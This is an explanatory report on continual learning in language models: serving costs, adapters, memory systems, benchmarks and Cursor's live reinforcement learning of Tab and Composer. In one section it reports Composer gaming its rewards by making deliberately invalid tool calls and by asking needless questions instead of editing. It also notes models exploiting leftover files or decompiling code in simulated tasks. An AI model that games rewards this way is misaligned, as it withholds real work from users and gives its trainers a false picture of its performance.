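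Deletion and consent rules give companies that already retrain periodically another reason to keep doing so. A team that retrains from scratch every month can honor most deletion requests by deleting the records from storage. If it switched to online learning, it would have to build a replay system or rely on approximate unlearning, which would add to the fixed costs that already make frequent releases expensive.

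These duties probably matter more for language models than for ad models. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers' plans, and a language model can repeat what it learned in plain words. An ad model that memorizes a click might just show someone more ads for similar products. If Parliament accepts Article 88bis, European companies will find it easier to justify training on chats, but they will still need a way to honor objections. Their business customers will also still want confidential information kept out of weights that competitors use.

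## Why do frontier models serve everyone with the same fixed weights?

If every customer had a private copy of a model, each copy could learn from its customer without revealing anything to other customers. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, because the chips that run it are efficient only when many users share the same weights.

### Reading the weights once for many users

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. Fetching is the slow part. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a typical GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one weight.

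Servers use this spare capacity by answering many requests together, so that each fetched weight serves the whole batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which inputs are short and every token uses every weight:

time per step = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Each step generates one new token for every request in the batch. The first term is the time to read N weights of p bytes each from memory at B bytes a second. The second is the time to do the arithmetic for b requests on chips that perform C operations a second. Only the second term grows with the number of requests.

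Suppose fetching all the weights takes 20 milliseconds, a common figure according to Pope. The arithmetic for one request then takes 1/300 as long, or 0.067 milliseconds.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 30 | 20 ms | 0.67 ms |
| 300 | 20 ms | 0.067 ms |
| 600 | 40 ms | 0.067 ms |

A user with private weights, as in the first row, needs 300 times as much chip time per token as a user in a full batch. Above 300 requests, a larger batch saves no more chip time per token and makes everyone wait longer.

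The gap is wider for a mixture of experts, a common design in which each token uses only some of the weights. Different requests use different weights, so the chips still fetch nearly all of them but do less arithmetic with each. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that such models need far more simultaneous users to be equally economical. If each token uses an eighth of the weights, the efficient batch grows from 300 requests to 2,400.

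Pope estimates that a batch of about 2,000 produces 128,000 tokens a second, roughly a thousandth of Google Gemini's traffic. One person reading one answer at a time can't fill such batches, but a very large business customer might, and could then have private weights at a reasonable price.

These costs explain why users share weights, but not why the weights stay fixed. If a company updated a single shared copy every hour, each fetch of the weights would still serve many users. The obstacles to such frequent updates are those already described, such as testing, forgetting and deletion.

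### Storing a million versions

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, so a million private copies would take up a million terabytes. Companies can store that much on disks, but a model has to be in GPU memory to answer quickly. One terabyte fills most of the memory on four of the newest GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes each. Even at $2 an hour per GPU, the price Pope uses as an illustration, keeping four GPUs ready for one user would cost about $5,800 a month.

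An adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model, needs much less space. The company stores the large model once and one adapter per user, so the total is

size of the base model + number of users × size of an adapter

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) uses this sum to show why adapters suit companies that need many specialized versions. The result depends heavily on the adapter's size, and an adapter with 0.1% as many weights as the model is fairly small. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives 1% as the usual figure, which can rise to 10% in mixtures of experts.

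| Stored for each user | Size per user | Total for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 1 terabyte | 1 exabyte |
| Adapter, 10% of the model | 100 gigabytes | 100 petabytes |
| Adapter, 1% of the model | 10 gigabytes | 10 petabytes |
| Adapter, 0.1% of the model | 1 gigabyte | 1 petabyte |
| 10,000 words of notes | 60 kilobytes | 60 gigabytes |

### How can thousands of adapters share one model?

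The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the output becomes

Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W.

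A company can add BA to W in advance, so that the adapter needs no extra computation when the model runs, but each adapter then needs its own full copy of the model. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps them separate. It computes Wx for all users together, then computes BAx with each user's own adapter. It stores the adapters in the server's main memory and copies only those needed for the current batch to the GPU.

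On one GPU running a model with 7 billion weights, S-LoRA served 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Serving a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled only 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. S-LoRA's speed barely depended on how many adapters were stored, because the number of requests active at once was limited, which also limited the number of adapters in use.

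These adapters were only about 0.1% of the model's size. Larger ones bring back part of the original problem, because each personal adapter is fetched for only one user in the batch. In the earlier example, fetching a 1-terabyte model takes 20 milliseconds. If each of 300 users has a 1-gigabyte adapter, the chips fetch another 300 gigabytes and the step takes 26 milliseconds. With 10-gigabyte adapters it takes 80 milliseconds, so each token costs four times as much as on the shared model, though still far less than with 300 private copies.

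The adapters also have to fit in GPU memory. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (*InfiniLoRA*, 2026) served 256 adapters of 1.69 gigabytes each on a mixture-of-experts model. When only a small share of the adapters fit, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds or more to start producing an answer, while the target was a quarter of a second. Their solution moves the adapters to separate machines that all copies of the main model can use. On average, it handled 3.05 times as many requests within strict time limits as earlier systems.

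Another recent system, *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), saves time by dropping the adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. It handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as the adapter support in vLLM, a widely used serving program, but lowered accuracy by an average of 2.89%. The largest gain came with 128 adapters, while the gain with four was at most 12%.

It's hard to tell from such figures which system is best. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviewed 62 of these systems and found that "vLLM" meant at least five different setups in the 27 papers that used it for comparison. Reported gains over vLLM ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times.

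The review also shows that most systems were tested with far fewer adapters than it would take to give everyone a personal one. The median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten systems reported any test with 1,000 or more. One platform lists a million adapter versions but had only 64 loaded in its serving tests. Real traffic can also be much easier to serve than traffic to personal adapters, which wouldn't be concentrated on a few favorites. At one provider with more than a thousand adapters for a model, the five most popular received over 70% of requests, so keeping those five in memory covered most of the demand.

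Still, the basic technology is already in ordinary use. vLLM and its competitor SGLang can load and remove adapters while running, and ten of the systems Kliukovkin reviewed combine serving with training or updating adapters. A company could use these tools to give each large customer an adapter that keeps learning.

### What adapters can't do

An adapter of rank 16 can change each layer's output in only 16 independent directions. Sheng and colleagues say that adapters can match full fine-tuning when adapting a model to a particular task, but this doesn't show that one small adapter could absorb years of varied experience.

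Adapters also prevent users from sharing some of the computation needed to process the same text. As a model processes its input, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole input again for every new word it generates. If a thousand employees ask about the same handbook, a shared model can process the handbook once and reuse the cache. If each employee has a different adapter, the stored results generally differ, so the server has to process the handbook a thousand times.

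When the developer releases a new base model, adapters trained for the old one no longer fit. The developer has to either retrain them, which requires keeping each user's data, or lose what they learned. Each adapter is also a separate model to test. If each one needs the 3,000 test requests calculated earlier for a single kind of harmful request, a million adapters would need 3 billion test requests for every round of updates.

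### Long inputs, retrieval and notes

Assistants mostly adapt to users through text, without changing any weights. The simplest method is to put the relevant history in the model's input and rely on in-context learning. If a user corrects an assistant's spelling of a colleague's name, the correction stays in the conversation and the model can follow it from then on.

Long inputs also take up memory that users can't share, because each conversation has its own KV cache. By Chen and colleagues' figures, a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3 70B takes up 1.05 gigabytes of memory, about as much as the cache for 3,500 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model, the adapter is as large as the cache for 70,000 tokens. A personal adapter can therefore need less memory than a long conversation, so memory alone doesn't explain why companies rely on text.

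Storing and reading the cache does limit how much history a model can use. Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 inputs longer than 200,000 tokens. Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that typical limits on input length rose from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 and stayed near that level, mainly because of the time it takes to read the cache. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, suggested that an assistant would need about 100 million tokens to match an employee's experience from a month on the job. At Pope's rough estimate of 1.7 kilobytes per token for Gemini, the cache for one user with that much history would fill more than half the memory of one of the newest GPUs. Models can save time by reading only part of the cache, but Pope expects answers to get worse if they skip too much.

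Retrieval avoids most of this cost by keeping documents outside the model. When a user asks a question, a search program adds a few relevant passages to the input. If a shop changes its returns policy at noon, an employee edits one document and the next answer can be correct. But the search has to find the right passage, and some knowledge isn't in any single passage. An experienced programmer's sense of which changes are likely to break a program, for example, comes from many small cases.

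Stored memory works similarly, except that the assistant or a separate program writes the text. Either one might record that a user is vegetarian or that a project's tests take an hour to run, and add the note to later conversations. ChatGPT already had a memory of each user in 2025. The coding assistants Claude Code and Codex replace old messages with a summary as a session grows, so that work can continue beyond the input limit, but the summary can omit a detail that matters later.

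Text notes have practical advantages over an adapter. A user can read, correct or delete a note, and the same note works with the next model. A note also takes effect immediately, whereas training an adapter takes time and can damage the model's other abilities.

### Do models get better with experience?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these substitutes work when an assistant has to improve through practice. The benchmark, released that June, has 301 problems in six areas: software engineering, radio monitoring, medical studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasts. The problems in each area share a hidden pattern that an assistant can discover from earlier problems.

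In the database task, a model answers 40 questions about product reviews and scores higher the fewer trial queries it makes. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. A model that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer trial queries. Partway through, the tables and formats change, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

Asawa and colleagues ran each system once with its memory of earlier problems and once with a fresh start on every problem. They counted the difference as gain, expressed as a share of the possible improvement:

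gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. This measures learning separately from ability, since a strong model could score well without learning anything.

The table shows eight of the twelve systems. "Full history" means plain in-context learning, with as many earlier problems in the input as will fit. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a list of lessons. The overall score compares each system's results with those of GPT-5.4 without memory.

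| System | Model | Gain | Overall score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
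| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. The comparison with ACE supports this well, since ACE did much worse than full history with the same model. The comparison with notes is mixed, since notes gained less than full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but more with Gemini 3.1 Pro (9.4% to 6.2%). The comparison with Mem0 supports it only weakly, since Mem0 gained almost the same as full history with GPT-5.4. The live leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives slightly different figures. There, Mem0 has a higher gain than full history (22.4% to 18.9%) but still a lower overall score.

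Full history also had an advantage because each task had only 12 to 120 problems, so much of the history could stay in the input. A year of daily work wouldn't fit, and the assistant would need to select from it or summarize it.

Learning varied widely between tasks. The top system clearly improved at sales forecasting and radio monitoring but barely at poker, software engineering or the medical studies. Systems commonly formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Saved notes can make this worse by carrying the mistake into every later problem.

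These results are already old. In early December 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and had no results for models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may well use their history better. Epoch AI measures how they learn over repeated plays of a card game, but it has kept its charts of that learning internal since September 2026. The leaderboard's benchmark also hasn't tested any method that changes weights, so it shows that text-based memory leaves room for improvement but doesn't show that training would do better.

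### Which kinds of change need new weights?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, compared both approaches by testing eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small language model, under four kinds of change. Some methods, including ACE and GEPA, only edited text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Other methods changed weights through supervised training or reinforcement learning, and two compressed information from the input into small internal updates.

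When the model had to learn three unrelated tasks in a row, GEPA learned quickly but lost nearly all its progress on financial questions once it moved on to biology. SDFT trains the model on new examples while keeping it close to its own previous version. It performed best and was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

SDFT did badly when facts changed. The test used 500 changed facts from each monthly update of Wikipedia, along with facts that had stayed the same. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best among the methods that changed weights. It made a small average gain of 1.6 points out of 100 on the changed facts, without a matching loss on the unchanged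 ones.

The third test was to predict whether a company's share price would rise in the 30 days after its annual report. The model trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Each report contains only a weak signal, so the model had to combine evidence from many reports. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from around 50% before training to about 62%, though fewer future years remained to test by then. Accuracy on future years fell with GEPA, ACE and GRPO.

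In the last test, models carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. ACE's written lessons raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which approach is better, because the models and sources of experience differed.

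The study concludes that editing text isn't enough for most kinds of change. The share-price test supports this convincingly, because no single fact would give the answer and the model had to learn a faint pattern from thousands of pages. The other tests are less convincing. GEPA forgot because it kept rewriting a single set of instructions shared by all tasks, and keeping separate notes for each task could avoid this. The study also didn't test retrieval, the obvious way to handle a changed fact. And an 8-billion-weight model probably follows long instructions much less reliably than a frontier model does.

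### How much demand is left for changing the weights?

Putting text in a model's input probably already meets most of the demand for remembering facts, such as a user's preferences, a company's documents or yesterday's news. A frontier model can use a fact as soon as it appears in the input, and the July study gives little reason to think that training would be a better way to add it.

Adding text to a model's input works much less well for skills that come with practice. On Continual Learning Bench, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Some of the remaining improvement may be impossible for any learner, because the poker and sales tasks involve chance, and newer models may have closed part of the gap. But an assistant that works on the same program for a year will accumulate far more experience than fits in its input, and much of what it could learn would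 be hard to put into notes.

Private notes and adapters also don't help other users. If a thousand programmers each correct the same mistake, their own assistants may stop making it, but the next customer's assistant will still make it. The developer could add the correction to the instructions that every user's model receives, but those instructions don't have room for millions of corrections. To pass on that many, the developer has to train the shared weights.

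## Which language models already learn from their users, and how?

Cursor, a company known for its AI code editor, has updated the shared weights of two language models several times a day by training them on users' reactions. One model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. The other, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole requests, such as fixing a bug.

### When should Tab make a suggestion?

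Whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what the user will do next. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the user can accept it with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

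GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate filter for this. A programmer named Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot ran a small logistic regression with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it trained the model with reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

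0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor can move the threshold to any value t by changing the rewards to 1 − t and −t. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

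The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The table assumes, for illustration, that users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
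| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total simplified reward | 50 | 106 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing suggestions that users would have rejected, which the reward was designed to encourage. The figures come from the company itself and compare two versions of a product, so other changes to the model may have contributed.

### Why Tab needs data from its current version

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The gradient of the average reward J is

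∇J = average of [reward × ∇log π(a | s)]

where π(a | s) is the model's probability of making suggestion a when the user's code is in state s. The average has to cover suggestions that the current model would make, with the frequencies at which it would make them.

Suppose an older version offered a certain edit 90% of the time in some situation and the current version offers it 10% of the time. The old records then contain nine times as many examples of that edit as the current version would produce. Engineers can correct for this by giving each example a ninth of its normal weight. But if the old version made another suggestion only 1% of the time and the current one makes it half the time, each old example of it needs 50 times its normal weight, and a few chance results can dominate the update. The correction gets less reliable as the versions' suggestions differ more.

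Cursor avoids the problem by deploying the new weights and collecting fresh data before the next training step. Jackson and colleagues write that this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so a hundred steps would take about six to eight days. With weekly releases, they would take almost two years.

Tab's training depends on data about how users respond to its own latest behavior, whereas the yarn-ad model can learn from clicks on ads that a different model selected, as Twitter's experimental models did. Quick releases would therefore still help Tab if programmers' habits never changed and staleness weren't a problem. The earlier cost formula doesn't include this benefit.

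Tab needs some random exploration. If it stopped making suggestions in some situation, it would collect no data on whether users would now accept one, just as a recommender can't learn whether users would click on an ad it never shows.

Tab's use of online reinforcement learning was unusual for a language model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) called it the first successful use of the method to improve a production service, which seems too strong, since recommenders have long adjusted to live responses. Cursor contrasted its approach with that of most other providers, which trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers and released a new model every few months.

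### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is much harder to train on user interactions than Tab because one request can involve dozens of actions. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding sessions and then refines it on real ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the second stage, which can produce a new version every five hours.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. It converts users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations. If it finds no significant loss of quality, it deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting data again.

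The weights serving users stay fixed until the next checkpoint passes its tests, so what Cursor calls "real-time RL" is periodic retraining with a warm start and a release gate, at up to five versions a day. Tab has a faster cycle, but it also collects a large batch of data for each step. Neither learns online the way Google's ad models do.

Copying the weights to the serving machines is no longer a serious obstacle. Composer 2, released in March 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one step of reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that the differences compress to a few gigabytes, even though training can change every weight. Cursor developed this compression for its simulated training, where it updates machines on several continents after every step. Federico Cassano, who led the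 research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the live loop uses the same technology. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs the serving machines, says the machines pause for only about 30 seconds to swap the weights.

### What did live training improve?

Cursor tested the results in a randomized trial on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2. It ran the trial in Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

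| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or any range of uncertainty. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% fall would have brought that to 9.7%. The benefit is modest, but even a small gain is worth having across so many requests.

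The first two measures may also be close to what the model was trained on, since its rewards came partly from its edits and from signs that users were happy or unhappy. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar weakness. This is less of a problem for response time, but a model could shorten that by doing less work.

Cursor can't use such a trial to approve each checkpoint because it would need too many users. By the sample-size formula from earlier, detecting a relative change of 3.13% from a starting rate of 10% takes about 147,000 users per group, if each makes one request. If ten checkpoints had contributed equally to that change, detecting each one's contribution would take about 15 million users per group. Cursor therefore has to rely mainly on automatic evaluations to decide whether to release a particular checkpoint.

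The main evaluation, CursorBench, uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. These tasks are closer to real requests than those in public benchmarks. The typical description is only 390 characters long, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also tests code quality, instruction following, and whether a model edits code when the user only asked a question.

Very small losses could still get through. If a model solved 61% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, chance alone would typically move its score by about two points in a single run. With a release every five hours, losses too small to detect against that variation could add up within a week, so the FDA's advice to also compare each version with the original would make sense here too.

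### Why Cursor still trains in simulation

In simulated training, the model can attempt the same task many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and 12 succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.75, so training gives each success a score of +0.25 and each failure −0.75. Each score measures how much better or worse the attempt was than the model's average on that task.

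Each request from a live user gets only one attempt. If it fails, the cause could be a bad decision by the model or a request that no model could have handled. Cursor has to average over an enormous number of sessions to separate the two, which is one reason each cycle uses billions of tokens. Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" for now and says GPUs sit idle for long periods because the training program has to wait for data from the latest weights.

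Live mistakes also affect people trying to get work done, whereas in simulation Cursor can let the model try strange approaches and discard the results. And users will abandon a poor model before there is enough feedback to improve it. Cassano concludes that live training can refine a good model but can't create one, and Dzhulgakov compares it to the cherry on top of a cake.

Real sessions let a model learn from how users actually react. A company can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer's reaction to a confusing explanation or an edit that goes too far is much harder to simulate. Cassano also says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it, using tricks to earn a higher reward. Training on live sessions removes that difference because the model trains in the same setting where people use it.

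Longer tasks will slow the loop down. In early 2026, users typically gave feedback within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for most of a day gets its first feedback at the end of the day. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Cassano expects to shorten the cycle at first, while the team finds stable settings, and then lengthen it because of these changes. Coding agents are therefore moving towards the slow labels that limited many teams in the Berkeley interviews.

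### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, reasonably assuming they were noise. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. The average reward for a real attempt is then −0.6. A discarded broken call doesn't directly affect training, which amounts to a reward of 0. Training makes real attempts at these tasks less likely because they usually fail, and since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

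In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower that part. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring live behavior and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

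Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But zero is too generous when a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug and it responds with an unnecessary question, because the programmer has lost time. Details like this are hard to get right in advance, and with a five-hour cycle a mistake can affect several versions before anyone understands it.

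Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such gaming more likely, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. But they say it also makes gaming easier to notice. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, which alerts the company to the problem.

I think this is right for faults that users can see. They notice a broken tool call or a pointless question within minutes, but a security flaw in otherwise working code may stay hidden for months after the user has accepted the edit and thanked the model. Users could also see GPT-4o's flattery, but enough of them liked it that their ratings made it worse.

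Simulated training needs careful monitoring too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the deleted function's form. In another it decompiled a program file to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor found these cases with monitoring software that uses AI agents.

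### What has happened since?

The announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention live training. Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, the same openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot that it had used for Composer 2. It attributed the improvement to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and new training methods. It is unclear whether anything that earlier versions had learned from users carried over. If it didn't, Cursor had to repeat live training after each major release, much as companies have to retrain adapters when the base model changes.

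One of the new methods gives the model feedback on a single step of a long task. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor adds a hint to the input at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the model's probabilities change. If the hint lowers the chance of the bad call from 30% to 1%, Cursor trains the model to bring that chance towards 1% without the hint. This technique, called context distillation, puts the hint's effect into the weights, and could do the same with users' corrections.

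SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). In July, SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes training on selected data, examples regenerated by Grok 4.5, and a wide range of simulated tasks. It does not mention learning from live users.

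By November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build at the end of that month. The best-documented live training loop for a large language model may therefore no longer be running. SpaceX could apply the same method to Grok but hasn't said publicly that it does.

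Other companies train language models on recent user behavior. Kuaishou uses each day's logs to update its recommender, which is built on a large language model. The leading AI labs use some conversations and ratings to train later versions of their assistants, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But none of these labs appears to have described updating its main assistant from live use several times a day.

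Engineers who have tried to train agents on production data report difficulties similar to Cursor's. Feng (2026), in *Learning on the job*, argues that training in a company's real workflow removes the need for a simulation but makes learning harder, because nobody can replay the interactions. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, recommends a method like context distillation because it gives feedback on every token, but found that it has problems with long sequences of tool calls.

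### Training for one task at a time

Researchers have also developed methods that change a model's weights during a request or soon after it. Most of their experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of Composer 2.

In test-time training, the model trains on the material in a user's request before answering it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) applied this to ARC, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid.

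If a puzzle has three solved pairs, the method makes three practice puzzles by hiding the answer to each pair in turn and using the other two as examples. Flipping and rotating the grids makes many more. The method trains a small adapter on these puzzles, uses it to answer the real question, and then discards it. An 8-billion-weight model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way, and accuracy was up to six times that of models with only ordinary fine-tuning. On difficult language tasks with ten examples each, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%.

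Since the adapter disappears after each puzzle, the model doesn't improve from one puzzle to the next. The method suits hard problems that come with several solved examples and are worth the extra computation. Most requests to an assistant don't include solved examples.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to read long documents. The model reads a document in chunks, predicts each next token, and updates some of its weights after each chunk. The weights then hold a compressed version of what it has read, so it needs a full KV cache only for the most recent text. Tandon and colleagues also train the starting weights to make these updates useful. A model with 3 billion weights processed a 128,000-token document 2.7 times as fast as a standard model, and its predictions improved as much with longer documents. It was much worse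 at finding one exact detail in a long text, because compression loses such details.

This could eventually help with the memory limits on long inputs. But the changed weights belong to one conversation, so a server would have to keep them separate for each user, and keeping them after the conversation ended would bring back the problems of forgetting and testing.

### SEAL and other ways to write training data

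A document is often poor training material by itself, because a model can learn to repeat its sentences without being able to use the facts in them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, which trains a model to write better training material. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model is fine-tuned on the self-edit using an adapter, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the most correct answers.

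The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by the untrained model | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes by the SEAL-trained model | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone added less than a point. After learning to write self-edits, the small model produced notes about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a test with ARC puzzles, a 1-billion-weight model also learned to choose its own training settings, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The researchers had picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve, and they tested it on only eight.

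SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting, and the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it learned new ones. The reward also requires questions with known answers, which a user's passage doesn't usually come with. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the model has to train on it first. A company could do the reward-based training before release and let the deployed model write and train on self-edits without a reward, but it would then have no direct check on whether a particular update had helped.

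Microsoft's Online Experiential Learning (Ye et al., 2026) extracts general lessons from records of actual use and collects them as text. It then uses context distillation to train the model to act as if those lessons were in its input. The improved model goes back into use and produces new records. Training makes lasting changes to the weights, but a person could read and check the lessons first. Training also doesn't need access to the user's own systems, which removes an obstacle for companies whose customers run agents on private data. The method remains a research framework and, unlike Composer, has no record in a commercial product.

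### Changing only a few memory slots

Recommenders can learn from each click partly because many of their weights are specific to one user or item. Sparse memory fine-tuning gives a language model similarly specialized weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.3-billion-weight model in which one layer is a table of about a million memory slots, and each token reads only a few dozen of them.

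When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that are especially relevant to that fact. The method ranks them with TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that looks for words common in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot i, the score is

(share of the new batch's reads that go to slot i) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison and nᵢ is the number of those batches that read slot i. If all 1,000 comparison batches read a slot, the logarithm is zero, so the method leaves that slot alone however often the new fact uses it. If only ten of them read it, the logarithm is about 4.5. Training then updates the slots with the highest scores and keeps everything else fixed.

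Lin and colleagues taught the model new facts and measured how much it forgot on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with a LoRA adapter. With sparse memory, it learned the new facts equally well, but its score fell by only 11%. A LoRA adapter, though small, changes the model's response to every input, whereas a memory slot affects only the inputs whose tokens read it.

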